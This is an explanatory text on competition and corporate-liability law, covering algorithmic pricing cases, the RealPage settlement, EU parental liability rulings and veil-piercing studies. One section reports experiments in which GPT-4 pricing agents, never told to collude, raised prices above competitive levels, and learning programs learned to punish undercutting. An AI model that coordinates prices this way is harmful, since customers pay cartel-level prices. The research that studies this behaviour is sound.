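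A travel agency's silence can support an inference of cooperation because the agency could have objected with one email, and an agency that knows of a cap on its rivals' discounts has less reason to fear being undercut. A busy agent might simply have ignored the message, but requiring proof of knowledge protects those who never opened it.

### One pricing program, two appeals

American courts have applied these ideas to software that recommends prices to competing firms. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), federal competition agencies have argued that there can be a violation if a software company invites competitors to act together and they then sign up, even if they have no direct agreement with each other. This closely resembles the reasoning in *Interstate Circuit*, except that a software licence may contain no invitation to act jointly.

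Two appeals concerned hotels that used the same pricing software from Cendyn. Each hotel continuously supplied its room prices and occupancy to the software, which recommended rates. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, in August 2025. Less than a year later, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
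| Agreement among the hotels | Guests dropped this claim on appeal | Guests alleged one, and the court found it plausible |
| Confidential data | No allegation that one hotel's data affected another's recommendations | Guests alleged that the software combined the hotels' data |
| When the hotels adopted the software | Over about a decade | Over 14 years |
| Freedom to reject a price | Yes, for staff with permission to override | Yes, but allegedly only in extreme circumstances |
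| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case can proceed |

Without the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, the Las Vegas guests had to argue that the separate software licences restrained competition. The Ninth Circuit compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all charge for late check-out, but they would still want to take business from one another. The court said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential data. It also left open whether handing a binding pricing decision to an outside company restrains trade. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

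The Atlantic City complaint is more persuasive because casino hotels have an unusual reason to cut room prices, since their guests also gamble. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy allegedly fell by 8 percent while room revenue rose by about 22 percent. Cendyn allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode its recommendations, and one of its executives had advised casinos to avoid a "race to the bottom". The Third Circuit wrote that it could think of no explanation for the high prices other than collusion.

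That goes too far on these facts. The complaint also compares 2022 with 2019. The hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 and charged 25 percent more, but US consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over the same period. The claim that hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations is ambiguous too. According to *Gibson*, the figure comes from Cendyn's marketing, and a hotel might accept nearly every recommendation because the advice is good. The guests will have to produce evidence on these questions at later stages of the case.

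Lawyers disagree about whether the two courts conflict. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes an emerging split, while Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different results to different allegations. The second view fits the opinions better, since the Ninth Circuit said it would consider an agreement to follow the recommendations harmful. But Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* rightly notes that the Third Circuit was unusually suspicious of pricing algorithms. It also finds that lower courts have tended to let cases proceed only when claimants allege pooled confidential data.

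### Restricting the data

Pooled data was also central to the US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists its main terms:

- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent.
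- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

The settlement also bars RealPage from collecting confidential data through market surveys or helping landlords discuss pricing strategies. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, Newsday reports, so the settlement is poor evidence of what a court would have decided. The settlement's advantage is that an inspector can check the age of training data much more easily than determine what a group of landlords understood.

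A later proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, a large apartment manager, extends the approach to pricing tools that a landlord develops itself, barring them from using confidential data from third parties or even from other Willow Bridge properties. The Justice Department maintains that it needs no evidence of direct communication between landlords, but no judge has had to rule on that position in this case.

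California's AB 325 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that uses competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term, according to Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability*. This definition covers even public prices. However, using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or similar arrangement, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that legislators dropped an earlier ban on algorithms that use competitors' confidential data.

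The larger change may be procedural. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, read the law as prohibiting the same conduct as before but making cases easier to bring. A claimant must plausibly allege a conspiracy but does not have to rule out independent action. New York has passed a law specifically on algorithmic rent-setting, and New Jersey did the same in 2026 with its FAIR Act.

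### High prices without instructions

These cases all involve a company in the middle. Experiments with pricing agents suggest that prices could be high even without such a company, shared confidential data or any message between competitors.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer claim to be the first to study collusion between language models experimentally, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). They had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself, but could not contact the other. Nobody told the agents to collude. One set of instructions warned them not to undermine profitability, and another reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets, and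 were higher under the warning about profitability. A firm could easily give that warning without thinking of its competitors.

The study builds on work by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, published in 2020. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from charging price p after seeing the previous round's prices, s. After each round it updates the estimate:

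new Q(s, p) = (1 − λ) × old Q(s, p) + λ × (profit + δ × best Q next round),

where λ is how quickly it learns and δ is the weight on future profit, as in the petrol station example. The researchers measured collusion as the share of the possible gain from competitive to monopoly profit that the programs achieved. Two programs typically achieved 70 to 90 percent. In the main version of the experiment, the figure was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually went back to the high price. The programs had thus learned to punish undercutting, which is what sustains the high price at the two petrol stations.

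These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and costs and competitors in a real market would probably change in that time. This objection is weaker for language models, which have already been trained on texts about competition. Language models can also divide up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms with lasting memory came to specialise in different products without communicating.

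However, two agents running on the same model are a favourable case for coordination, whereas real competitors may use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies these differences, for example by giving some agents less access to competitors' past prices. The algorithm's design also matters. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research in which prices depended on whether a program learned only from what it earned or also from what it would have earned at other prices.

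The best evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations. A 2024 study summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects* found that, in areas with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not after only one did. If the software only predicted demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition between the programs. The result is less certain because the researchers had to infer from price patterns when each station had adopted the software.

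### Should liability still require communication?

Under the European test, two programs that only react to public prices have had no contact. An American claimant would have to show an agreement, but there was none between the firms and perhaps none between the programs. Customers still pay the same high price as they would under a cartel.

The American antitrust scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of the present rule in 1962. He argued that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals would respond, because any competent manager considers this. A duty to price as if rivals did not exist would amount to price regulation by judges. Firms also know what to avoid when the rule requires communication. An honest petrol station owner can stay out of private talks with competitors, but she may not know whether an economist would consider her margin too high.

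Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose whether to keep prices high, so penalties could deter them. Kaplow argued in a 2013 book that the law should focus on coordinated high prices and the harm they cause, not on how the firms communicated. Excusing firms that coordinate without communicating spares the firms best able to do it. These firms are often in markets with few sellers, where customers have the fewest alternatives. This objection is stronger if software lets more firms coordinate without communicating.

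Joseph Harrington, an economist, has suggested prohibiting certain pricing algorithms instead of looking for an agreement between them. A tester can feed a program a sudden price cut by a competitor and record its response, but can't test a manager's thoughts this way. Matching a rival's cut may be punishment or ordinary competition for customers. To tell which, the tester would have to check whether the program later led prices back up, and whether it would have charged less against a competitor that never retaliated. A regulator could run such tests before anyone used the software, and order changes without treating its users as members of a cartel. Fines and damages for past prices are harder to justify when a firm bought an ordinary pricing program, had no contact with its competitors, and could not have known what the program would learn.

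## Holding a parent company liable under EU competition law

Once a competition authority has proved a cartel, it must decide who pays the fine. The managers who fixed the prices may work for a small subsidiary, while the profits go to a parent company that sent nobody to the cartel's meetings. EU competition law addresses this by applying its prohibitions to "undertakings" instead of companies. An undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies and even the person who controls them. If a subsidiary joins a cartel, the whole unit has broken the law. Lawyers call this the single economic entity doctrine.

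The unit has no legal personality, so the European Commission has to address its decision to particular companies or people. It usually makes the parent and the subsidiary jointly and severally liable, which means it can collect the whole fine from either.

### Akzo Nobel and the presumption

A parent and its subsidiary form one undertaking if the parent exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary. It does so when the subsidiary follows the parent's instructions in all material respects instead of deciding its own conduct on the market. The Commission has to show that the parent could exercise this influence and did. It does not have to show that the parent took part in the cartel or knew about it, as Botteman and Patsa explain in *The construct of parental company liability*.

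Companies in the group usually hold the evidence that a parent actually used its influence over a subsidiary. In *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a €20.99 million fine that the Commission had imposed on five companies in the Akzo Nobel chemicals group for a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. The top company, Akzo Nobel NV, had not taken part, but it directly or indirectly owned all the shares in the other four. According to European Sources Online, the court held that full ownership alone was enough to presume decisive influence. The same presumption applies when a parent owns nearly all of a subsidiary. The parent can rebut it by proving that the subsidiary acted independently. If the parent owns less, the Commission normally has to prove the influence with other evidence.

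Akzo Nobel argued that only influence over commercial policy in a narrow sense, such as pricing and distribution, should count, and that its subsidiaries largely decided these matters themselves. The lower court replied that all the economic, organisational and legal links between the companies were relevant. This broader test makes the presumption much harder to rebut, because a parent that leaves prices to local managers will normally still approve budgets and appoint directors.

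### Goldman Sachs as a parent

In July 2005 the investment bank Goldman Sachs became the indirect parent of Prysmian, an Italian maker of power cables that belonged to a cartel. In 2014 the Commission held Goldman jointly liable for €37.3 million, about a third of Prysmian's fine of roughly €105 million, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Parental liability of investment funds for cartel practices*.

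Goldman had invested through funds that at first owned all of Prysmian. After 41 days the funds began selling shares to others, and their stake fell to about 91 percent and then 84 percent. Goldman said that only about a third of the money in the funds was its own, which would give it an economic stake in Prysmian of roughly 28 percent. But Goldman controlled all the votes until Prysmian listed its shares in May 2007.

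In *The Goldman Sachs Group v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the presumption rests on the control that comes with full ownership, not on ownership itself. A parent with all the votes has the same control, so the presumption applies to it too. Goldman objected that a share register is easier to check than voting arrangements. The court answered that a company that has kept all the votes for itself must know it has them.

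The funds' stake dropped to about 46 percent when Prysmian listed and 26 percent six months later, so the Commission relied on evidence of actual influence for the period after the listing. Three of Prysmian's ten directors were Goldman employees, and the Commission pointed to links between Goldman and two others, including past advisory work. Goldman staff also sat on Prysmian's strategic committee, and Goldman received monthly reports. Goldman replied that five of the ten directors could not pass a resolution.

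The point about formal power is fair, but the shareholders had appointed this board in February 2007, when Goldman still had all the votes. The Commission could also rely on the evidence as a whole, even if no single item proved influence. The court dismissed the appeal, so neither a stock market listing nor a minority stake necessarily ends a parent's liability.

### Working out a fine

A fine for a cartel cannot exceed 10 percent of the undertaking's total turnover in the preceding business year. If F is the amount the Commission calculates before applying this cap and T is the turnover, then

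fine = the smaller of F and 0.10 × T.

Under the Commission's 2006 guidelines, F depends mainly on sales of the cartelised product. For example, a subsidiary might have a total turnover of €100 million, including €60 million from a product whose price it fixed for four years, and belong to a parent with a group turnover of €2 billion. The Commission might start with 15 percent of the product's sales, or €9 million, and multiply this by four to get €36 million. It then adds another 15 percent of one year's sales as an extra deterrent, making F €45 million.

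| Turnover that counts | Cap | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary's €100 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| Group's €2 billion | €200 million | €45 million |

In this example, the group's size keeps the cap from reducing the amount the Commission calculates, but does not increase that amount. If each subsidiary had a cap based on its own turnover, a group could limit its fines by putting each product with a cartel risk into a separate company with few other sales. Each fine would then be at most a tenth of that company's small turnover.

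In the real case, Akzo Nobel's companies complained that the fine exceeded 10 percent of the turnover of one of them, Akzo Nobel Functional Chemicals. The lower court rejected this. The group's turnover was €13 billion, so the cap was €1.3 billion, about 62 times the fine.

### Suing a subsidiary for its parent's cartel

*Akzo Nobel* attributes a subsidiary's infringement to its parent. *Sumal* (2021) concerned a subsidiary's liability for its parent's infringement. In 2016, the Commission found that Daimler and other truck makers had colluded on prices from 1997 to 2011. A Spanish company, Sumal, then sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary, Mercedes Benz Trucks España, for damages, according to Agence Europe's *Victims of competition law infringement can claim damages from parent company’s subsidiary*. The Commission's decision did not name that subsidiary.

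The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed such claims if the victim proves both the economic, organisational and legal links between the two companies and a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the infringement. Stibbe's *Landmark ECJ ruling* explains that the second link can exist if the parent's cartel concerned the products the subsidiary sells. A subsidiary that sells Daimler's trucks could therefore be sued, but one that only insures its cars probably could not, even if Daimler owns all of it.

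This condition implies that one corporate group can contain several undertakings, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Red pill or blue pill* (2021) points out. The condition also makes *Sumal* fairer to subsidiaries than an ownership test would be, since a subsidiary cannot give its parent orders. The main advantages for victims are practical. They gain more courts in which to sue and can still rely on the Commission's finding of an infringement, as *Court of Justice Sumal judgment civil liability of subsidiary* notes.

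### Can a parent rebut the presumption?

White & Case's *Institutional investors can face parental liability just like other corporate parents* says the presumption "has in practice never been rebutted". This is a law firm's observation about cases up to the lower court's 2018 *Goldman Sachs* ruling, not a systematic count. Covington's *Parental liability in EU cartel enforcement* (2018) says more cautiously that rebuttal is very difficult.

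| Evidence offered | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Akzo Nobel's subsidiaries set their own commercial policy | Other links to the parent also counted |
| Prysmian's managers determined its commercial policy | Goldman produced no specific emails or minutes to confirm this |
| Prysmian's board publicly declared its independence | The declarations did not prove that what they said was true |
| Gosselin, a Belgian removals company, held no shareholders' meeting in the relevant period | Its parent could have influenced it informally |

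One parent, a Dutch foundation called Portielje, persuaded the lower court in 2011 that it had rebutted the presumption, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2013. The French oil company Elf Aquitaine escaped a fine in 2011, but only because the Commission had not properly explained why it rejected the company's evidence. Neither case shows what evidence would rebut the presumption.

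Goldman complained that the lower court had demanded impossible proof. It is certainly hard to document instructions that nobody gave. Some of the obvious evidence can even hurt the parent. If it shows that it ordered its subsidiary to obey competition law, it also shows that it gives the subsidiary orders. *The Akzo presumption* (2018), a dissertation published by the Norwegian competition authority, puts the objection in its subtitle: *The Akzo presumption; rebuttable in theory, but conclusive in practice?*

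The second objection is that the parent pays without being at fault. The EU courts answer that the undertaking committed the infringement and that the parent is part of the undertaking. This answer is consistent, but it depends on the presumption that the parent actually influenced the subsidiary. If it did not, the two were not one undertaking, and the parent is paying for another undertaking's infringement.

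The Court of Justice of the European Union defends the presumption as balancing the need to punish cartels and prevent new ones against the presumption of innocence, the parties' rights of defence and the principle that only the offender should be punished. The court's adviser in *Akzo Nobel* had also relied on the need for effective enforcement, according to Akin Gump's *Parent companies face rebuttable presumption of liability in Europe*.

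Deterrence is a strong argument for fining an ordinary parent, which can replace the subsidiary's managers, audit its sales staff and take its profits. A fine on the parent gives the people with these powers a reason to use them. The argument is weaker where the parent really had left the subsidiary alone, and the right of rebuttal is supposed to protect such parents. The absence of successful rebuttals does not prove that the presumption is wrong, because most parents do supervise companies they wholly own. But the presumption would be fairer if the Commission published examples of evidence sufficient to rebut it, much as the CFIUS regulation lists rights that do not give a minority investor control.

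### One unit as a defence in America

American corporate groups often want courts to treat them as one unit, because a single unit cannot make the agreement that section 1 of the Sherman Act requires. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a jury had found that Copperweld and its wholly owned subsidiary Regal Tube had conspired to keep a new competitor out of the steel tubing business. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary have the same interests, and that a company should not face a conspiracy claim just because it runs a business through a subsidiary rather than a division.

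The Court did not require proof that the parent had supervised Regal closely, because the parent could take full control whenever it wished. The EU test formally requires that the parent actually influenced the subsidiary, but the presumption of influence narrows the difference between the two tests when the parent owns all of the subsidiary.

*American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) set a limit on treating separate businesses as a single entity. The league's 32 teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, which gave Reebok an exclusive licence to make branded headwear. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its own licence, sued. The teams argued that they acted as a single entity in licensing their logos. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because each team was a separate business with its own interests and could otherwise have competed to sell licences.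 Acting through the joint company did not make their decision unilateral, although the teams could still argue that the arrangement was reasonable.

In both cases, the test is whether the parties would otherwise make independent business decisions. But US law, unlike EU law, presumes that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts, as Constantine Cannon's *A warning for corporate parents in the EU's Akzo Nobel case* explains. US law can therefore treat a group as one unit when its members are accused of conspiring with each other, but as several companies when someone seeks damages. EU law is more even-handed. It also generally exempts agreements within an undertaking from the ban on cartels, but it makes the group share responsibility for what its members do with outsiders.

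### X and Elon Musk's other companies

In December 2025 the Commission applied the doctrine outside competition law when it fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission objected to X's paid "verified" checkmarks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. The DSA caps fines at 6 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover, so the maximum fine depended on who counted as the provider.

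According to *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission had first treated the provider as Elon Musk and every company he controlled. This "Musk Group" included the rocket company SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company, the brain implant maker Neuralink and the AI company X.AI. Tesla was not on the list. Techyes (2024), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that regulators would exclude Tesla because it was publicly traded. After *Goldman Sachs*, a stock market listing would not be enough by itself. The better reason would be that Musk lacked decisive influence over Tesla, but someone would have to examine whether that was true.

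X replied that most of these companies had nothing to do with its service and so lacked the specific link that *Sumal* requires. The Commission answered that *Sumal* concerns a subsidiary's liability for its parent's conduct, whereas it was holding owners liable for a subsidiary's. That answers the objection for X's owners, but not for SpaceX, which was not being treated as an owner of X. The final decision names only X's Irish company, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk, so the problem does not arise. The Commission relied on the chain of full ownership for the companies, and for Musk it also cited his posts announcing changes to the checkmarks and to researchers' access.

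The Commission was less definite about the cap. It described the relevant turnover as that of the whole economic unit "ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk", but X had supplied figures only for X Holdings. This did not affect the result, because the three fines, of €45 million, €35 million and €40 million, were each below 6 percent of X Holdings' turnover alone. The published decision omits that turnover, but it must have been at least €2 billion, since the fines' total of €120 million was also within 6 percent. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) confirms that the fine was not based on the revenues of Musk's other private businesses.

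The Commission therefore did not have to decide whether SpaceX's revenue counts. A good textual argument for counting it is that the DSA borrows its definition of turnover from EU merger law, which adds the revenue of every business in which the undertaking holds more than half the votes. If Musk is part of the undertaking, that includes his other majority-controlled companies. Counting their revenue would not make them pay the fine. The argument against counting it is that, after *Sumal*, unrelated businesses with the same owner may be separate undertakings. A court would have to decide the question if the fine were larger.

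X.AI Holdings challenged the decision in February 2026, arguing that the doctrine does not apply to the DSA at all and breaches the principle of personal liability (*X.AI Holdings v Commission*, notice of the claim, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The Commission's reading is well supported for the cap, because of the link to merger law. It is less secure for deciding who must pay, because the DSA places its duties on a "provider", a term it does not define, rather than on an "undertaking".

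X.AI Holdings also objects that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed. The infringements began in August 2023, and the company became X's ultimate parent only in March 2025, but it is jointly liable for the full €120 million. In the power cables case, the Commission held Goldman liable only for the years in which it was Prysmian's parent. X, X Holdings and Musk have also brought challenges, and the US government asked to intervene in support of them on September 24, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission said the next day it was ready to defend the decision in court.

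## Piercing the corporate veil and how predictably courts do it

The European Commission can presume that a parent influenced a subsidiary it wholly owns. A claimant who asks an American court to pierce the corporate veil, making a shareholder pay the company's debts, usually has no such presumption to rely on. In most states, the claimant has to prove that the shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, and that respecting the company's separateness would lead to fraud or injustice. Some states also require proof that the domination caused the claimant's loss.

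Suppose Rosa owns all of a catering company, which fails owing a supplier $80,000. She never held a board meeting and made every decision herself, which helps the supplier prove domination. If the company failed because it lost its customers, the supplier will probably still lose the case. An unpaid debt is not enough to show injustice, because nearly every piercing claim involves one. The supplier has a much better case if Rosa moved $60,000 to her own account when she knew the bill was due. If the court pierces the veil, she owes the full $80,000, not just the $60,000 she took.

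Courts usually work through a list of factors. *Finding Order in the Morass*, by Macey and Mitts, collects many of them, including too little capital, neglected formalities, and mixing the company's money with the shareholder's. Some courts count a failure to pay dividends as a reason to pierce the veil, while others count the payment of dividends. Either could be relevant, since dividends can drain a company and their absence can suggest that nobody treated it as a real business. But a list that includes both gives a company's owner little guidance.

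### The English rule after Prest

English courts pierce the veil in far fewer situations. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013). Michael Prest, an oil trader, owned a group of companies through a structure he refused to explain. He had used the group's money as his own, and one director of its main company appeared to have been the cleaner for him and his wife, Yasmin. When the couple divorced, the trial judge estimated his net assets at £37.5 million and ordered him to pay her £17.5 million, partly by having two of his companies transfer seven properties to her.

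The trial judge did not think Prest had misused the companies in a way that justified piercing, but believed that divorce law gave the court a wider power to reach their property. The Court of Appeal disagreed. In the Supreme Court, Lord Sumption limited piercing to cases of evasion. According to New Law Journal, he required that a person deliberately evade or frustrate an existing obligation, liability or restriction by interposing a company he controls. *Jones v Lipman* meets this test because the seller made his promise before he transferred the property to his company. Prest had not used his companies to evade an obligation to his wife.

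Lord Sumption distinguished evasion from concealment, in which a company merely hides the people who are really acting. IndiaCorpLaw's *Petrodel v Prest* (2013) explains that a court can identify those people without piercing the veil. It can also find that a shareholder acted jointly with the company, or that the company holds property on the shareholder's behalf. Yasmin Prest won on this last ground. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) reports the court's finding that the companies held the seven properties on a resulting trust for her husband. A resulting trust can arise when one person pays for property that is put in another's name.

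The results of Lord Sumption's test are easier to predict than those of the American one, mainly because it applies to so few cases. It would not help Rosa's supplier, who had a claim only against the company, because Rosa herself had no obligation that she could use the company to evade. The test's authority was uncertain at first. Lord Walker noted that the court did not strictly need to discuss piercing, and Lord Clarke noted that the parties had not argued the distinction between concealment and evasion. Later courts have nevertheless adopted the test.

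### Claiming affiliates' profits without piercing

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc.* (2025), the claimant wanted the profits of affiliated companies but had never tried to pierce the veil. Developer John Dewberry owned Dewberry Group and about 30 companies that each owned a commercial property. The Group's staff managed and marketed the properties, and it apparently charged the property companies less than the market rate. The Group reported losses for decades, while the property companies made tens of millions of dollars.

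A competitor, Dewberry Engineers, owned the trademark in the name and sued the Group for using it. Federal law entitles a successful claimant to the "defendant's profits", but on paper the Group had none. The trial court treated the Group and the property companies as "a single corporate entity" and awarded nearly $43 million. An appeals court agreed, worried that businesses would otherwise learn how to infringe trademarks without paying.

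The Supreme Court unanimously set the award aside. Justice Kagan wrote that the defendant is the party the claimant sues, and that Dewberry Engineers had sued only the Group. The award could not include the property companies' profits without piercing the veil, and Dewberry Engineers admitted that it had not tried to prove the facts needed to do so.

The Court left several other options open. Debevoise's *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025) points to piercing the corporate veil and to a provision that lets a court replace an inadequate award with a just sum. Justice Sotomayor added that courts need not accept "clever accounting" that hides a defendant's real gain. If the Group charged $2 million for work worth $5 million, a court might count the $3 million difference as its profit. That would be easier to defend than taking all of the affiliates' profits, because the affiliates owned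 the buildings that earned the rent.

Crouch (2025) warns in *Corporate Shells and Legal Loopholes* that the *Dewberry* decision could show businesses how to limit trademark liability. A business could put the infringing work in one company and the income in others. The risk is greatest when a claimant sues only the first company. Suing the others too would avoid the problem in *Dewberry*, but the claimant would have to show that they were liable.

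### How often courts pierce

Judge Frank Easterbrook and law professor Daniel Fischel wrote in 1985 that piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Researchers have studied whether piercing is rare, whether lawyers can predict it, and whether courts reach the right results. These are separate questions, and answering the first two does not answer the third.

Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, counted veil-piercing decisions in the legal database Westlaw up to 1985. Courts pierced the veil in 636 of the 1,583 cases, or 40.18 percent. The rate was almost half for companies with one shareholder and 35 percent for private companies with more than three. Courts never pierced the veil of a publicly traded company, but only nine cases involved one. The overall rate hardly changed from one decade to the next.

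Hodge and Sachs (2008), in *Piercing the Mist*, applied the same method to a sample of cases from 1986 to 1995. They found that courts pierced the veil in 35.53 percent of 228 decisions, and they saw a growing reluctance to pierce. But a sample of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the rate may not have fallen at all. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, in *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit*, combined several studies with newer data and found no significant downward trend. They also found that courts almost always apply the same doctrine to limited liability companies (LLCs), a newer and now very common form of business.

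Many commentators expected courts to pierce more readily when the shareholder is another company, because the people who own the parent keep their own limited liability even if the parent has to pay. Thompson found the opposite, with courts piercing in 37 percent of cases involving corporate shareholders and 43 percent of those involving individuals. In Hodge and Sachs's sample, courts made a parent liable in only 8 of 47 cases, or 17 percent. *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (Matheson 2009) is devoted to veil piercing against parent companies.

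### Contract and tort

Thompson also found that courts pierced in 42 percent of contract cases but only 31 percent of tort cases, which involve civil wrongs such as negligent accidents. Commentators had expected courts to pierce more often for tort victims, because a supplier can check a company's finances, ask for a personal guarantee or charge more for the risk, while a pedestrian hit by the company's van can't.

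*Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) examined 2,908 cases and found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims. This result differs from Thompson's partly because the two studies classified fraud differently. If a shareholder lied about the company's finances to get credit, Thompson counted the case as contract, because the two sides had made a bargain. Oh put fraud in its own category, which had the highest success rate of the civil claims.

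Courts pierced the veil in 327 of Thompson's 779 contract cases and mentioned misrepresentation in 98 of the cases they pierced. Across all his cases, they pierced 94 percent of the time when they found misrepresentation. If that rate also held for contracts, about 104 of the contract cases involved misrepresentation. Without those cases, courts pierced in 229 of 675 contract cases, or 34 percent, and the gap between contract and tort piercing rates would shrink from 11 percentage points to about 3.

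Thompson reports that contract claims still succeeded more often than tort claims after he removed misrepresentation cases from both groups. The rest of the disagreement may come from the different cases in the two studies. Hodge and Sachs found a slightly higher piercing rate for tort than for contract, but they had only 28 tort cases. The evidence therefore gives no good reason to believe that courts favour contract creditors who were not deceived.

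### What written opinions leave out

All these studies count written opinions. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, argue that this makes the studies unreliable, because as few as 3 percent of federal trial judges' decisions come with an opinion that researchers can easily find. Judges choose when to write one and how to justify the result.

Settlements and dropped claims distort the sample too. Suppose there are 100 piercing claims, of which 40 are so strong that the shareholders settle and 40 so weak that the claimants give up. Courts decide the other 20 and pierce in half of them. A researcher who reads those decisions will find a rate of 50 percent and may conclude that outcomes are unpredictable, although the parties could easily predict 80 of the 100. The rate could stay at 50 percent even if the law became much stricter, because the parties would settle or drop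 different cases.

Boyd and Hoffman instead followed federal lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2005 from the first complaint onwards and recorded the results of more than 550 motions about piercing. Excluding defaults, in which the defendant does not contest the claim, claimants won about 85 percent of the motions that judges resolved. Boyd and Hoffman estimate that claimants got some value from piercing in nearly 78 percent of the lawsuits.

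The docket study is better evidence of how useful a piercing claim is in litigation than of how often shareholders have to pay, so it does not show that courts pierce twice as often as Thompson thought. The 78 percent figure counts cases where the claimant defeated an early motion to dismiss, which only allows the lawsuit to continue. It also includes lawsuits that settled before a judge had rejected the piercing claim, and the claim may have added nothing to the settlement. Only about 10 percent of the motions ended with a court piercing the veil on the merits, or 20 percent if default judgments are included.

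### Can anyone predict the result?

Some factors appear to predict piercing very well. The table shows how often courts pierced when they mentioned each one, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Factor the court mentioned | Thompson, to 1985 | Hodge and Sachs, 1986–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Company was the shareholder's "alter ego" | 96% (181) | 98% (40) |
| Misrepresentation | 94% (169) | 100% (21) |
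| Too little capital | 73% (120) | 89% (37) |
| Neglected formalities | 67% (151) | 79% (34) |
| Domination and control | 57% (551) | 75% (44) |

The first row hardly helps predict whether a court will pierce, because courts tend to call a company an "alter ego" once they have already decided to. Misrepresentation is more useful because a lawyer can look for it before the trial. Domination has the lowest rate, as expected if it is only half of the test.

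Boyd and Hoffman tried to predict results from facts available before the judgment, such as the company's size, the claimant's allegations and the judge's political leanings. Their model reduced prediction errors by nearly 22 percent for motions but only 2 percent for whole cases. A piercing motion had about an 80 percent chance of success against a company with fewer than 300 employees and less than 20 percent against one with more than 2,100, although the sample contained few large companies.

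In the model, the most conservative judges also had a nearly 95 percent chance of deciding a motion for the claimant, and the most liberal judges had less than a 50 percent chance. The estimate for liberal judges is imprecise, but a gap anywhere near that size would be a serious criticism of the doctrine, since shareholders cannot know which judge they will get. The poor result for whole cases is a weaker criticism because the model did not have bank records or witnesses. A lawyer who knows whether Rosa took the $60,000 should be able to do better.

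Macey and Mitts used software to analyse the text of 9,380 opinions. They argue that courts pierce the corporate veil for three reasons: to achieve the purpose of a statute, to stop shareholders from obtaining credit by misrepresentation, and to protect the orderly sharing of an insolvent company's assets among its creditors. They consider the traditional factors only rough signs of these reasons, and too little capital a particularly poor predictor.

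Peter Oh, who produced the 2010 count, re-examined this result with Douglas Barnard in 2026, and they describe the work in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They read and classified 1,000 opinions, then compared their classifications with those of three programs: a copy of Macey and Mitts's model, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a program that combined the other two with further features of the text. Claude and the combined program matched their classifications more often than the older model did. They then applied the combined program to another 16,202 opinions. They found that capital and formalities were important after all, but that combinations of words and phrases mattered more than any single factor.

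The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Macey and Mitts found no case in which a court pierced the veil only because a company had too little capital. Too little capital can still matter in combination with other factors, for instance when a shareholder starts a company with almost no money and then lies about it to a lender.

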